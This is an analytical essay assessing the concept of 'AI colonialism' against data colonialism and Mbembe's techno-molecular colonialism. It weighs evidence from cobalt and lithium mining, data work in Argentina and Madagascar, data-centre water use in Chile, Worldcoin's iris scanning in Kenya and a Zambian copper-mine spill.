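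Treating the structure as a history requires showing how each form of extraction descends from colonial rule. For minerals this is often easy. Foreign companies were mining gold in Papua New Guinea while it was under Australian administration, which ended in 1975. For data, the connection is less direct. TNI (2023), a report from the Transnational Institute in Amsterdam, argues that capital from the colonies paid for industrial technology, which needed wage workers, and that the market then spread from labour to the rest of life, until conversations with friends and even bodily functions became commodities in the form of data. Each step is plausible, but the account is too broad, because colonial profits also helped to pay for railways and hospitals, and few people would call a hospital a colonial institution today. A convincing history of data extraction would have to identify something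 more specific that passed from colonial rule to technology companies, such as a legal doctrine or a way of ranking people.

The three meanings support one another best when colonial history explains the supply chain. British rule in Singapore helps explain why gutta-percha passed through the city and why the profits ended up in London. For AI, researchers would have to show that particular places supply ore and low-paid data work because of what colonial rule did to them, and not only because of their geology or wages. Geology explains why the Congo has cobalt, but not why the Congolese gain so little from it. Researchers can partly test the link by mapping where AI's minerals and data workers come from and checking whether the places match.

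### Does the conclusion follow?

Mollema's premise about shared characteristics can't by itself support a claim about a single structure, because shared characteristics can have separate origins. Mining companies and data companies, for example, might both exploit weak laws simply because doing so is profitable.

The best reason to join data and natural resources in one structure is that their shared features have a common cause. Mollema finds that cause in history, though he grants that his grouping is "not uncontroversial" because some scholars see colonialism as an episode that ended. The companies may be another common cause. Amazon sells a smart speaker, keeps the recordings, runs the data centres that process them and buys the hardware, so one management decides how much data to collect and how much metal and electricity to pay for. This connection doesn't depend on a disputed claim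 about the sixteenth century, but it shows only that the structure is corporate. Whether it is also colonial depends on who supplies the data, metal and electricity.

Much of the extraction also has little to do with AI. Mollema says that data is extracted "in service of" AI, but Mezzadra and Neilson list many other uses, including security, purchase tracking, consumer finance and high-speed trading. On the material side, Yılmaz reports that the world produced 62 billion kilograms of electronic waste in 2022 and properly collected and recycled only 22.3 per cent of it. That total includes items unrelated to AI, such as old fridges and washing machines.

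Mollema could answer that advertisers and lenders use AI too. Google and Meta choose which advertisements to show with machine-learning models, and many lenders use such models to score borrowers. His paper cites the historian Yarden Katz, who argues that after whistleblowers exposed the misuse of "Big Data", the same methods reappeared under the name "AI". If Katz is right, the line between data for advertising and data for AI is partly a matter of branding. This supports the premise, but it loosens the term "AI" so much that AI colonialism becomes hard to tell apart from data colonialism, although Mollema says they are not equivalent. He would do better to say that digital capitalism joins data and minerals, with AI as its fastest-growing part. That claim would also fit the fridges better, since some of them now connect to the internet.

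The hardest difference to explain away is that people can copy data without using them up. If a company copies a novelist's books to train a model, she still has the books, and a rival company can copy them the next day. A ton of ore, by contrast, can go to only one smelter. In the gutta-percha trade, once merchants had taken the latex, the trees were gone and nobody in Malaya could sell any more of it.

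Crawford and Joler connect data and natural resources through the work of the Indian writer and activist Vandana Shiva, who describes colonialism as the start of a series of enclosures, in which private owners took over things that communities had shared. Land and forests were enclosed first, then water, and then companies began to enclose plants and knowledge through patents. Crawford and Joler argue that AI companies do the same when they build private models from public data. The data may remain public, but the company owns the model, which is where the value lies.

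Their example is the 2015 agreement that gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospital in London. The example is poor because the app DeepMind built for the hospital detected kidney injuries with a standard National Health Service formula, not a model trained on those records. The general point doesn't depend on this example, though. In the 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture and the chemical company W. R. Grace held a European patent on a way of using neem tree oil against fungi. Indian farmers had long used neem, and they kept their trees and their knowledge, but the patent took away the freedom of others to sell a product based on that knowledge in Europe. Shiva and her allies challenged the patent, and the European Patent Office revoked it in 2000.

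The neem case shows that taking something can follow old colonial patterns, and be worth resisting, even when it does not run out. People can also lose income when their work is copied. A translator keeps every text she has translated, but she may lose customers to a model trained on those texts. So data extraction can be harmful even though data can be copied, and data can still belong to a colonial structure that includes mines.

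The difference between knowledge and ore affects what the victims can reasonably demand. If a company has enclosed knowledge, a government can order it to license its model cheaply or publish it, and everyone can then use the model at the same time. Ore cannot be shared this way, because a ton that one country keeps is unavailable to others. The people near a mine need a share of the metal's price, a cleaner river or the power to stop the digging, and publishing a model gives them none of these.

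## Does the evidence show one structure?

If one colonial structure takes both data and natural resources, the same regions should supply AI's minerals, labour and data and bear the damage, while the same firms and countries take the gains. This can be tested against production and trade figures. *Artificial intelligence colonialism*, an article on human rights in the Global South, describes nearly this pattern, with the wealth going to an elite living mainly in the Global North and the low pay and ecological damage falling on the South.

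This prediction matters most if "one structure" means a supply chain or a continuous history. If it means only a shared pattern, companies could take ore on one continent and data on another without weakening the claim.

### Cobalt and lithium

Critics of AI often point to cobalt and lithium, most of which goes into batteries. The 2025 figures below come from two US Geological Survey summaries, Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026) and Jaskula's *Lithium* (2026). A dash means the survey lists no separate output for that country.

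| Country | Cobalt mined (tonnes) | Lithium mined (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 230,000 | – |
| Indonesia | 44,000 | – |
| Madagascar | 3,900 | – |
| Australia | 3,700 | 92,000 |
| China | 2,000 | 62,000 |
| Chile | – | 56,000 |
| Zimbabwe | – | 28,000 |
| Argentina | – | 23,000 |
| World | 310,000 | 290,000 (without the US) |

Cobalt fits the prediction well. The Congo, a Belgian colony until 1960, mined nearly three-quarters of the world's supply, and most of the refining takes place in China. Lithium fits less well because Australia, a rich country, is the largest producer. However, national totals don't show whose land the Australian mines are on.

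Demand for neither metal depends much on AI. According to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), which an industry body commissioned, electric vehicles took 113,000 of the 276,000 tonnes of cobalt used worldwide in 2025, and portable electronics took 93,000. AI had only a marginal influence on demand. Some portable devices need bigger batteries because of it, and some data centres get their electricity from gas turbines, whose parts can contain cobalt alloys. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the energy sector, which includes electric cars, power grids and solar panels, drove about 75 per cent of the growth in demand for the main energy minerals in 2025.

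Data centres add more to demand for some other materials. The International Energy Agency (IEA), as quoted by the investment newsletter The Oregon Group, estimates that the growth of data centres will require amounts in 2030 equal to 2 per cent of 2024 world demand for copper and for silicon, 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium, a metal used in some advanced chips. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's gallium, according to the IEA. So gallium, for which data centres' relative demand is largest, comes mostly from a country that builds leading AI models itself.

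Most of the companies that profit from Congolese cobalt are foreign. The Chinese company CMOC accounted for about 40 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2025, and Glencore of Switzerland for about 11 per cent. CMOC bought control of Tenke Fungurume, one of its two big Congolese mines, from the American company Freeport-McMoRan in 2016, according to AidData's *Tenke Fungurume Copper Cobalt Mine*. The China Global South Project cites a Congolese government report which found that Chinese companies had extracted minerals worth $10 billion and built only $822 million of the infrastructure they had promised. Of all the mining figures, this one looks most like Potosí, but it compares the infrastructure with the gross value of the minerals, and the companies also had to pay for digging, wages and taxes.

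The Congolese government can do things that no colony could. In February 2025 it banned cobalt exports because low prices had cut its tax revenue. No village that sent men to Potosí could have shut down the silver trade. In October the government replaced the ban with quotas of at most 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of what the country mined in 2025. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the Congo's main cobalt export, rose by more than 300 per cent during 2025. S&P Global reports that in July 2026 the government announced it would revise its mining law to widen state control over strategic minerals. But the ban also helped competitors. Indonesian producers could sell freely at the higher price, and they probably supplied more cobalt to the world market in 2025 than the Congo did.

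### Data work in Argentina and Madagascar

Paola Tubaro's *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) traces both minerals and data work from Argentina and Madagascar, so it is the most direct study of whether the two kinds of extraction go together.

Tubaro uses "dual footprint" to mean the total impact of AI on the natural and social surroundings that supply it. She adapts the idea from ecology, where a footprint measures, in a single unit (originally land), all the resources a population uses. She also borrows from studies of "bad labour", which track the insecure or dangerous work behind a rich country's imports. Official statistics don't separate data work from other business services, so she describes the footprint rather than calculating it. She draws on published research, reports, and the websites and databases of governments, the US Geological Survey and the World Bank.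 She analyses no new data in the article, although several years of fieldwork shaped her view.

Argentina is the United States' second-largest foreign supplier of lithium. Economic instability has discouraged the investment that would let Argentina process more of its minerals at home, and the country had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022. Argentinians also do data work for American platforms, mainly to earn dollars. Many are university-educated men in their twenties and thirties who have another job. That job gives them the social protection that the platforms do not, so Tubaro argues that the platforms free-ride on Argentine employers.

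Madagascar's nickel and cobalt come mostly from Ambatovy, a joint venture between a Japanese and a South Korean company. In 2023 Japan, South Korea and other East Asian countries bought about two-thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports. Mining made up 32.2 per cent of the country's exports in 2021 but only 1.07 per cent of government revenue.

Data workers in Madagascar serve clients in France, the country's former colonial ruler, mostly through small local companies. Nine out of ten are under 35, and three-quarters have a higher education degree. They earn little compared with the cost of living in the capital, Antananarivo, and many of the youngest live with their parents. They have little chance of promotion, because French clients either keep control of the work or give the middle-management jobs to contractors in North Africa.

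Tubaro finds that in Argentina employers outside the AI industry pay part of the cost of the work, and in Madagascar families do. She concludes that by paying so little, the industry "fails to ensure the conditions of its own production".

The two cases show that one country can supply both minerals and data work, but not how common this is, because Tubaro picked countries that export both, and Madagascar mines only about 1 per cent of the world's cobalt. She says companies also send data work to India, Kenya and Venezuela, none of which appears by name in the Geological Survey's lists of cobalt and lithium producers. The United States has supplied data workers since the mid-2000s.

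Colonial history explains some of these flows much better than others. France ruled Madagascar, and the shared language and similar legal systems make it easier for French companies to send work there. But much of the island's nickel and cobalt goes to Japan and South Korea, which never ruled it, and South Korea was itself a Japanese colony until 1945. The United States never ruled Argentina either.

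Tubaro gives no hourly wages, so it is hard to tell how the gains from data work are shared, but a rough comparison is possible. A market research firm that she cites put the world market for data services at $3.77 billion in 2024. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Even if all the money in the data services market had gone to data workers, it would have been less than 1 per cent of that spending. This suggests that AI companies could afford to raise data workers' pay, though it doesn't prove that the pay is unfair. Tubaro wants AI researchers to disclose how many data workers they use, where these workers live and what they earn, which would allow a much better test.

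Tubaro is also sceptical of the word "extraction", on which the single-structure claim relies. Crawford calls AI an "extractive industry", and Tubaro replies that extraction is "a generic metaphor difficult to operationalize", meaning that researchers would struggle to observe and count it. She would keep the word for abstract discussion of how global production works, much as people use "globalization", and would use footprints to show where each impact falls and on whom. Her criticism is fair, because none of the theorists of extraction has said how much of the gain must leave a place before a trade counts as extractive. But Tubaro doesn't quantify the labour half of her own footprint either.

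### Data centres

Data centres fit the prediction worst, because most of them are in rich countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that in 2024 data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours of electricity per inhabitant in the United States and less than one in Africa.

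The strain of running AI therefore falls largely on the countries that lead in it. Data centres caused about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Tubaro notes that they use about 20 per cent of the metered electricity in Ireland and 25 per cent in Virginia. She also places the carbon and water footprints of AI computing mainly in the leading countries, but argues that the mining footprint spreads to poorer ones.

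The gains from AI are more concentrated than the strain it causes. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A family living next to a data centre has no more say over it in Virginia than in Chile, and possibly less than a government that can refuse a permit. This is good evidence of corporate power, but the pattern doesn't divide neatly into North and South.

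The African electricity figure shows a different kind of inequality from Potosí's. The Spanish took men and silver from the Andes, whereas Africa has very few data centres. One could reasonably object that Congolese copper helps to build computers that few Congolese use, but the figure can't show who benefits, because it records electricity use only where the machines are. When somebody in Kinshasa asks a chatbot a question, the electricity used may appear in another country's total.

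### The water figure from Chile

One widely read account of a data centre harming a poorer country contained a large error. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* describes how people in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, fought Google's plan to build a data centre there during a long drought. The book originally said the centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as all of the municipality's roughly 88,000 residents.

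Andy Masley (2025) pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that this would leave each resident with about 0.2 litres a day, much less than a person needs to drink. In her correction, Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that labelled its figures as litres when they were in cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. She credited Masley with raising the question, and WIRED (2025) reported on the episode.

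Google told the Chilean government that the centre could use 169 litres of water a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The residents of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. By this corrected calculation, the centre could use about 4.5% more water than the residents did, so Hao now writes that it "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

Masley thinks this is still misleading, because 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission for the same amount and used about a fifth of it. At that rate the Cerrillos centre would use a little over 1 billion litres a year. The local water system serves about 650,000 people and sells about 54 billion litres a year. Masley puts the centre's likely use at 3 per cent of that, but by his own figure for The Dalles it would be closer to 2 per cent. If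 Google drew the full amount all year, it would be about 10 per cent.

Hao keeps the maximum because the centre was only a proposal and there is no scientific consensus on how much to reduce such figures. She adds that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it applied for 48 per cent more at its three data centres in Aragon, Spain. "Could use" is accurate for a permit, but readers who don't know the number is a maximum will probably expect the centre to use that much.

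Hao made a similar correction to her global projection. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That range is for withdrawals, meaning all the water that data centres and the power stations supplying them take in. According to the study she relied on, only about a tenth of it would evaporate, and most of the rest would return to its source.

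Masley also rejects the chapter's colonial framing, and describes the data centre as a trade in which a country accepts some water use in return for taxable industry. The smaller number doesn't settle that dispute. In a drought, a new user that takes even 2 per cent of a city district's water matters to residents, and whether the arrangement is colonial depends more on whether they could refuse it and what they would get in return. Chile supplies minerals as well as hosting data centres. It mined about 19 per cent of the world's lithium in 2025 and supplied 54 per cent of American lithium imports between 2021 and 2024.

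### Training data

Training data are much harder to trace to their origin than ore. An English sentence may have been written in Lagos, Manila or London, and usually nothing in it shows where its author lived. The indirect evidence points towards rich, English-speaking countries. For instance, the study of AI-generated pictures found a bias towards the English-speaking world, which makes most sense if a large share of the training material came from there.

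People in rich countries may supply much of the data used to train AI models, and companies in the same countries own most of the models. The complaint that AI misrepresents poorer countries partly assumes this, because a model usually describes a culture badly when it has learned too little from its people. A region can hardly be the main source of training data and also be nearly missing from it. Critics can still argue that companies take data from poorer people on worse terms, but the volume of data can't confirm this because the claim is about how companies get the data.

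Data and labour can also come from different places. A worker in Antananarivo might label pictures of French shops, in which case the labour would come from Madagascar and the data from France. In other cases the same person supplies both, as with the workers Tubaro describes who record their own voices to train speech recognition.

### China's position

China doesn't fit a division of the world into a rich North and a poor South. It refines 74 per cent of the world's lithium and 76 per cent of its cobalt but accounts for only 2 to 8 per cent of copper, cobalt and nickel mining, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a bulletin from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Chinese companies invested roughly $120 billion in foreign mines between 2023 and 2025, and they control about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity.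 China also has a large share of the market for components that other countries use in their own technology, such as magnets, silicon wafers and semiconductor parts.

China's control over rare earth supplies gives it power over rich countries too. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, and some car makers elsewhere had to cut or stop production, according to the IEA. In AI, China ranks second, far behind the United States. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

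Some of this fits Couldry and Mejias's account, which already names the United States and China as the two centres of data colonialism. It is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the structure as one unbroken history, because China never ruled the Congo and Hong Kong was itself a British colony until 1997. The best reply is that colonial history explains the Congo's position as a seller of minerals better than it explains China's position as a buyer. Industrial mining in the Congo began under Belgian rule and was built for export. When the Chinese company CMOC bought the Tenke Fungurume mine from an American company, it took over an existing place in that trade.

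Chinese ownership doesn't make the relation with workers equal, either. The China Global South Project reports that CMOC confined workers at Tenke Fungurume to the site for about two months during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that thousands of them went on strike in May 2020. They returned to work the same day, after the company agreed to pay them an extra $100 a day and a bonus.

### Which reading fits which flow

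Cobalt supports the historical reading, at least for the Congo. It doesn't support the supply-chain reading well, because most of the metal goes into cars and portable devices that would exist without AI. Lithium doesn't support either reading very strongly, since Australia and China mine more than half of it. Gallium is a better example of a mineral that AI needs, but it comes mainly from China, so it isn't evidence that poor countries supply rich ones.

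Data work is the strongest evidence of a supply chain, because it goes directly into AI systems and the clients are often in richer countries. It supports the historical reading only where the work follows an old colonial tie, as between France and Madagascar. In Argentina and Madagascar, companies also buy labour for less than it costs a society to support the worker. This happens in many export industries, so it doesn't set AI apart.

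The figures for data centres mostly contradict the prediction that poorer regions bear the damage. They do support the prediction that gains are concentrated, but the gains don't all go to the same firms. CMOC and Glencore profit from cobalt, while five American companies own most of the computing power. A chain of purchases links the two groups, but nobody controls both ends of it.

The evidence on training data supports "one structure" at most in the sense of a pattern. A company can take a novelist's books in London and a mine's ore in the Congo without asking the people most affected. The two cases may then deserve the same criticism, but none of these figures shows a link between them.

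## Where do the three concepts part ways?

The three concepts overlap enough for Mollema to group them under one name, but they differ on basic questions, including who the victims are and what would help them. Mbembe used the phrase "techno-molecular colonialism" so rarely that the middle column of this table also draws on his other late work. In the last column, "narrow" refers to harms that AI systems themselves cause, and "broad" to the whole supply chain behind those systems.

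| | Data colonialism | Techno-molecular colonialism | AI colonialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is taken | Human life, in the form of data | The energy and matter of living things, from nerve signals to breathable air | Broad: data, labour, minerals and energy. Narrow: people's say over how others describe and judge them |
| Who is colonised | Potentially everyone, with former colonies hit hardest | Africans first, then a growing share of humanity and other living things | The Global South, including marginalised groups in rich countries |
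| Scale at which power acts | The personal profile and the society-wide database | From the cell to the planet | Broad: the global supply chain. Narrow: the single decision, image or answer |
| Place of nature | Mostly background | Central | Broad: central. Narrow: almost none |
| Place of race | An inherited ranking, to which data may add new ones | Essential | Central to most accounts |
| Relation to capitalism | Prepares a new stage of it | Capital treats all life as matter to use, while states sort people at borders | Strengthens digital capitalism |
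| Remedy | Regulation and collective resistance | Disenclosure, repair and a universal right to breathe | For Mollema, political, ecological and epistemic disenclosure of AI |

### The widest differences

The concepts differ most over nature. Couldry and Mejias's two main claims do not depend on minerals such as the copper in a phone. Mollema uses AI colonialism in its broad sense, which includes minerals, and treats nature mainly as something that companies mine, burn for power and damage. Mbembe goes further and does not separate nature from people. Mollema quotes him on the "consubstantiality between the soil and the human person", meaning that the two share one substance, since the dead return to the soil. On that view, a company that poisons a river injures the people who live beside it even if they never drink the water.

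The three concepts differ in how much they depend on race. In a society with no racial ranking, most of data colonialism would survive, since companies could still record everyone's movements and profit from them. Techno-molecular colonialism would disappear, because Mbembe holds that there is no colonialism without structural racism. AI colonialism would lose many of its best-known cases, such as the health programme that passed over Black patients, but a model could still present one culture's knowledge as universal. Mollema would probably dispute this last point, since he calls race the central organising principle of both colonialism and coloniality.

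Couldry and Mejias, like Mbembe, think that almost anyone could become a victim. They begin with users in general and add that people in former colonies suffer most, whereas Mbembe begins with what Europeans did to Africans and argues that similar treatment is spreading. In *How To Develop A Planetary Consciousness*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he says that risks which once fell only on certain classes or "races" now fall on others too. But he does not fully endorse the claim by the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff that the rest of the world is becoming like Africa.

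Mollema defines the victims by their lack of power. He counts China and Russia as part of the North, and he quotes the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who describes the South as everything "sacrificed" to capitalism, colonialism and patriarchy. This is a defensible political use of "South". But if the South consists of whoever gets sacrificed, AI harms the South by definition, and no figures about mines or data centres could disprove it.

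The row on capitalism does not show a disagreement about borders. Couldry and Mejias mainly oppose the companies that collect data, and they treat the state mostly as those companies' partner or regulator. Mbembe told Noema that the market is in one respect more open than the nation-state, because anyone who can buy or sell may take part, whereas a nation-state depends on deciding who belongs and who must stay out. He is still critical of the market, and he doubts that people can rely on digital platforms that helped to turn the world into "a burning house". But he treats the border as a colonial problem in its own right, which leads him to very different remedies from those of Couldry and Mejias.

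### Iris scans in Kenya

World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people cryptocurrency if they let a metal sphere called the Orb scan their irises. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind it. The project is meant to let people prove online that they are human, which is becoming harder as AI systems get better at imitating people.

According to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, World was collecting data in Kenya by May 2021. In April 2022 BuzzFeed News reported that World had stored almost half a million iris scans to train its algorithms. That June, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company to restrict its processing of Kenyans' data, but the company replied that it would continue.

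World launched its currency in July 2023, and crowds gathered at its scanning sites in Kenya. Meyer (2023) reported in *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme* that more than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up, and that each received 25 tokens worth about $50. According to CIPIT, Kenya accounts for a quarter of World's customers. The interior ministry suspended the project on 2 August 2023, and the data protection commissioner cancelled the company's registration on 5 September.

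The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, and four other organisations took the matter to court. On 5 May 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled that World had collected the data unlawfully and violated the constitutional right to privacy. She found that the companies had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, that some had never registered, and that they had not shown that data sent abroad would be adequately protected. She also held that consent obtained with cryptocurrency was not freely given. She ordered the companies to destroy the data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision and barred them from collecting more on the same terms.

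The commissioner's office confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling. According to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026), World would like to resume operations in Kenya under a revised framework.

Data colonialism explains much of this. An iris becomes data only when somebody scans it, and World reorganised a small part of life in Kenya, with queues and paid operators, to produce the scans. The relation was unequal. The court found that operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf, which is worse than the commuter accepting her map app's terms unread. The applicants added that World's privacy policy sent disputes to arbitration outside Kenya. World also supplied an ideology by suggesting that its token might be a path to a universal basic income funded by AI.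 A European manager at Tools for Humanity told Reuters that the company itself would probably not provide that income.

The payment doesn't fit Couldry and Mejias's theory well. They describe people who hand over data continuously in daily life and get no share of the proceeds. World paid $50 for a scan that takes a few minutes, and the court objected that the offer might be irresistible, not that it was too small. On that reasoning, a higher price would have made the consent less free. World's defenders could reply that this treats poor adults as unable to decide what to sell, and could cite the judge's remark about "desperate and poor Kenyans." She also found that people received vague information and that operators agreed to the terms for them. These are stronger reasons to reject their consent, because they would apply to rich people as well.

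Data colonialism also doesn't explain why Kenya was so prominent. World scanned people in Europe too, and in March 2024 Spain's data regulator ordered it to stop in Spain.

AI colonialism explains the location better. Mohamed and colleagues had warned that companies test unfinished systems on people with little legal protection. World's early users helped train its iris recognition before the currency they were waiting for existed. MIT Technology Review concluded in 2022, as quoted in the technology newsletter Disconnect, that these people were not really the product's intended users, and that their eyes and bodies were "simply grist for Worldcoin's neural networks". Tech Policy Press already called the scheme techno-colonialism that month.

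The concept also helps identify a gap in the court's remedy. The judge ordered the companies to destroy the personal biometric data, but her orders do not mention algorithms trained on it. If World used Kenyan scans to improve its iris recognition, it may have kept that improvement after deleting them. The narrow sense of AI colonialism barely applies, since nobody has shown that World's system misjudged Kenyans or misrepresented their culture. The case concerns how a company obtained data for an AI system, which is where AI colonialism and data colonialism overlap.

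Techno-molecular colonialism focuses on the body. World's Orb turns the texture of an iris into a string of numbers, which is close to what Mbembe means by power that now breaks into bodies and makes them calculable. World said in 2023 that it kept only this code and that nobody could reconstruct the image from it. That would not answer Mbembe's objection, which is to turning a living eye into a code.

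His picture of an economy that no longer needs everyone's labour also fits well with World's promise of a basic income. World asked people who might lose their work to AI for scans of their eyes and offered them money in return.

Kenyan history supports the colonial reading more directly than any of the three theories does. From around 1920 the British administration made African men, but not settlers, carry the *kipande*, a registration paper with their fingerprints, so that employers and police could control their movements. The independent Kenyan state later pursued its own biometric scheme, the Huduma Namba, which Kenyans also contested in court.

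Mbembe's concept does little to explain how World's project in Kenya was stopped. He describes a government by capture that does not need people to explain themselves, but World needed people to walk up to the Orb, and Kenyan judges and officials stopped the project by asking what those people had understood and agreed to. A colony could not have ended the relationship in this way. *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska, 2026) describes how World exploited legal uncertainty, grew fast and lobbied the government, then lost to political and legal opposition.

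Natural resources hardly come into the case. The Orb contains metal and World's computers need electricity, but neither featured in the court's findings. A commentary in CIO Africa compares World's collection of Kenyans' data to foreign mining of cobalt and manganese. The comparison highlights a similar pattern of taking, but no supply chain connects the mines to the people queuing at an Orb in Nairobi.

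### A copper mine in Zambia

On 18 February 2025, a dam at a Chinese-owned copper mine in northern Zambia collapsed, releasing about 50 million litres of acidic waste into a stream that feeds the Kafue River. Fish died far downstream, and Kitwe, a city of about 700,000 people, shut off its water supply. Zambian copper is sold on a world market, so nobody can say how much of this mine's output ends up in data centres.

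Data colonialism hardly covers the disaster, because the acid would have killed as many fish if the mine had kept all its records on paper. The mine's owners may well track their workers with cameras and sensors, and Couldry and Mejias could analyse that.

Even the digital side of copper mining mostly falls outside the theory of data colonialism, which concerns human life. KoBold Metals, a Californian company that is developing a large copper deposit in Zambia, uses AI to search for promising deposits, but the data it searches are geological.

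The broad sense of AI colonialism covers the mine. Mollema counts China as part of the North, so the mine's Chinese ownership is consistent with his claim that the South bears AI's ecological damage. But the label "AI" doesn't fit most of what went wrong, because the world needs copper mainly for wiring, buildings, vehicles and power grids, and the dam could have collapsed even if AI did not exist.

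Mbembe's concept fits best because he writes about harms like contaminated water. It also fits Zambia's history, because Cecil Rhodes is Mbembe's example of the link between colonial plunder and present-day extraction. Rhodes founded the British South Africa Company, which governed the territory until 1924 and kept its mineral rights until Zambia became independent in 1964. In Zambia, the link is the ownership of the same copper-bearing ground.

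His vocabulary is less useful for deciding who owes what to whom. In September 2025 a group of Zambian farmers sued two Chinese-owned companies for $80 billion. To win, they have to show who built the dam, who ignored its defects and how much each farmer lost. His claim that power breaks open the Earth applies to all mines, including safe ones, so it doesn't help them show any of this.

### Regulation and resistance

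Couldry and Mejias want governments to limit what companies may collect, and they want people to resist together. In *Data Grab* they argue for working within the existing system, against it and beyond it. A campaigner might, for example, support a privacy law, join a boycott and help build a non-commercial platform. They don't think consent rules are enough, since, as Acevedo and colleagues point out, data extraction is cumulative, and each small act of consent adds to a power that nobody agreed to.

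The Kenyan case shows what regulation can achieve and where Couldry and Mejias would want more. Under the ruling, World may return if it assesses the risks properly, registers and gets consent without inducements, and it could then scan as many irises as before. The court did not decide whether a private company should build a worldwide register of people.

The collective part of the case is closer to their hopes. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, only a "data subject", the person the data describe, can complain to the commissioner. The five organisations were not data subjects, and World's lawyers argued that they had no right to sue. The judge let them proceed because the constitution allows people to defend rights on behalf of others and in the public interest. This matters particularly for data colonialism, because if the harm comes from combining many people's data, one person's complaint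 about one scan will always understate it.

Nora Mbagathi, who directs the Katiba Institute, welcomed the deletion. She said that companies treat people, especially in Africa, as "an extractable data source", language similar to Couldry and Mejias's.

### Disenclosure and the right to breathe

Mbembe's remedy is "disenclosure", a word he takes from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy and uses for the removal of barriers that colonialism built in land, body and mind. The idea starts from enclosed land, which is the easiest case because colonists took it and shut the inhabitants out. According to Mollema, Mbembe also calls race an "enclosure of the world", since it confines people to an identity that others made for them and bars them from full humanity.

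Mbembe builds this on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote about the mental effects of colonial rule. In Mollema's reading of the argument, colonised people first recover an image of themselves that doesn't come from the coloniser. A new kind of human being can then emerge, one who owns himself and can meet others as equals. People can open up to others in this sense without becoming the same, and Mbembe denies that difference requires separation. *Out of the Dark Night* (Mbembe, 2021) connects self-reliance with openness, describing decolonisation as an "active will to community" whose goal was "to stand up on one's own and to create a heritage".

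The universal right to breathe extends this to the planet. In the Noema interview, Mbembe defines breathing as the capacity to take part in "the vital flows that constitute us all". He draws on the thought of the Dogon, the Yoruba and peoples of the Congo Basin, for whom, he says, living things share breath. He wants new rights that do not depend on the nation-state, including a right to move freely, which he thinks would lead to something close to a borderless world. He argues for this right on historical grounds, because for most of the modern age, people of African descent who had to move often moved in chains.

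Unlike most compensation law, a right to breathe would cover the fish and the river in the Zambian case as well as the farmers. It is much less clear who would enforce it. The farmers went to a Zambian court because it could summon the companies. A right that does not depend on states would need some other body with that power, and Mbembe does not name one.

The remaining part of Mollema's remedy is repair. He treats disenclosure as a kind of reparation because he thinks colonialism damaged things that people need in common. Deleting the Kenyan iris scans stopped a wrong, whereas cleaning the Kafue River would repair damage already done. The difference is also practical, because a company can erase a file in a moment but a poisoned riverbed may take years to clean.

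### Disenclosing AI

Mollema applies disenclosure to AI in three ways that match his reasons for calling AI colonial. Political disenclosure means making "technologies of disenclosure", software and devices that remove barriers between people without creating new ones. He says whether a system qualifies depends on who makes it, where and from what resources, and on the safeguards in place where people use it. He also insists that local projects stay connected to a worldwide movement, because he thinks isolated ones are bound to fail.

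Ecological disenclosure means repairing the ecosystems that AI depends on and reopening common spaces to those who lost access to them, including other species. Mollema thinks the industry should become sustainable before anyone presents AI as good for society or the climate. Epistemic disenclosure means giving power to "the wretched of AI", a phrase adapted from Fanon. Mollema has in mind families harmed by automated fraud detection, communities profiled by police software, and people whose knowledge AI systems discredit.

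One way to give these people power is to involve them in designing AI. Mollema discusses a proposal for this by Mohamed and colleagues called "reverse tutelage", in which people at the margins teach those at the centre how to build and use AI. He worries that it repeats the old story of a generous North allowing the South to take part. But he would keep the idea if it also included marginalised people in rich countries and worked as an exchange between them and whoever dominates AI.

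Mollema also draws on Birhane and colleagues, who warn that industry can co-opt participation, that participation cannot replace democratic decisions, and that it tends to reproduce existing inequalities of power. He fears that companies could use the word to make unjust projects look ethical.

World shows how this could happen. Its operators in Kenya were often Kenyans, and hundreds of thousands of people took part. Participation was not enough, because they lacked the power to change the project's purpose or stop it. A workshop with users would not have given them that power. Mollema mentions an idea that comes closer to doing so, Dan McQuillan's proposal for "people's councils" of citizens or workers who could push back against AI that affects them.

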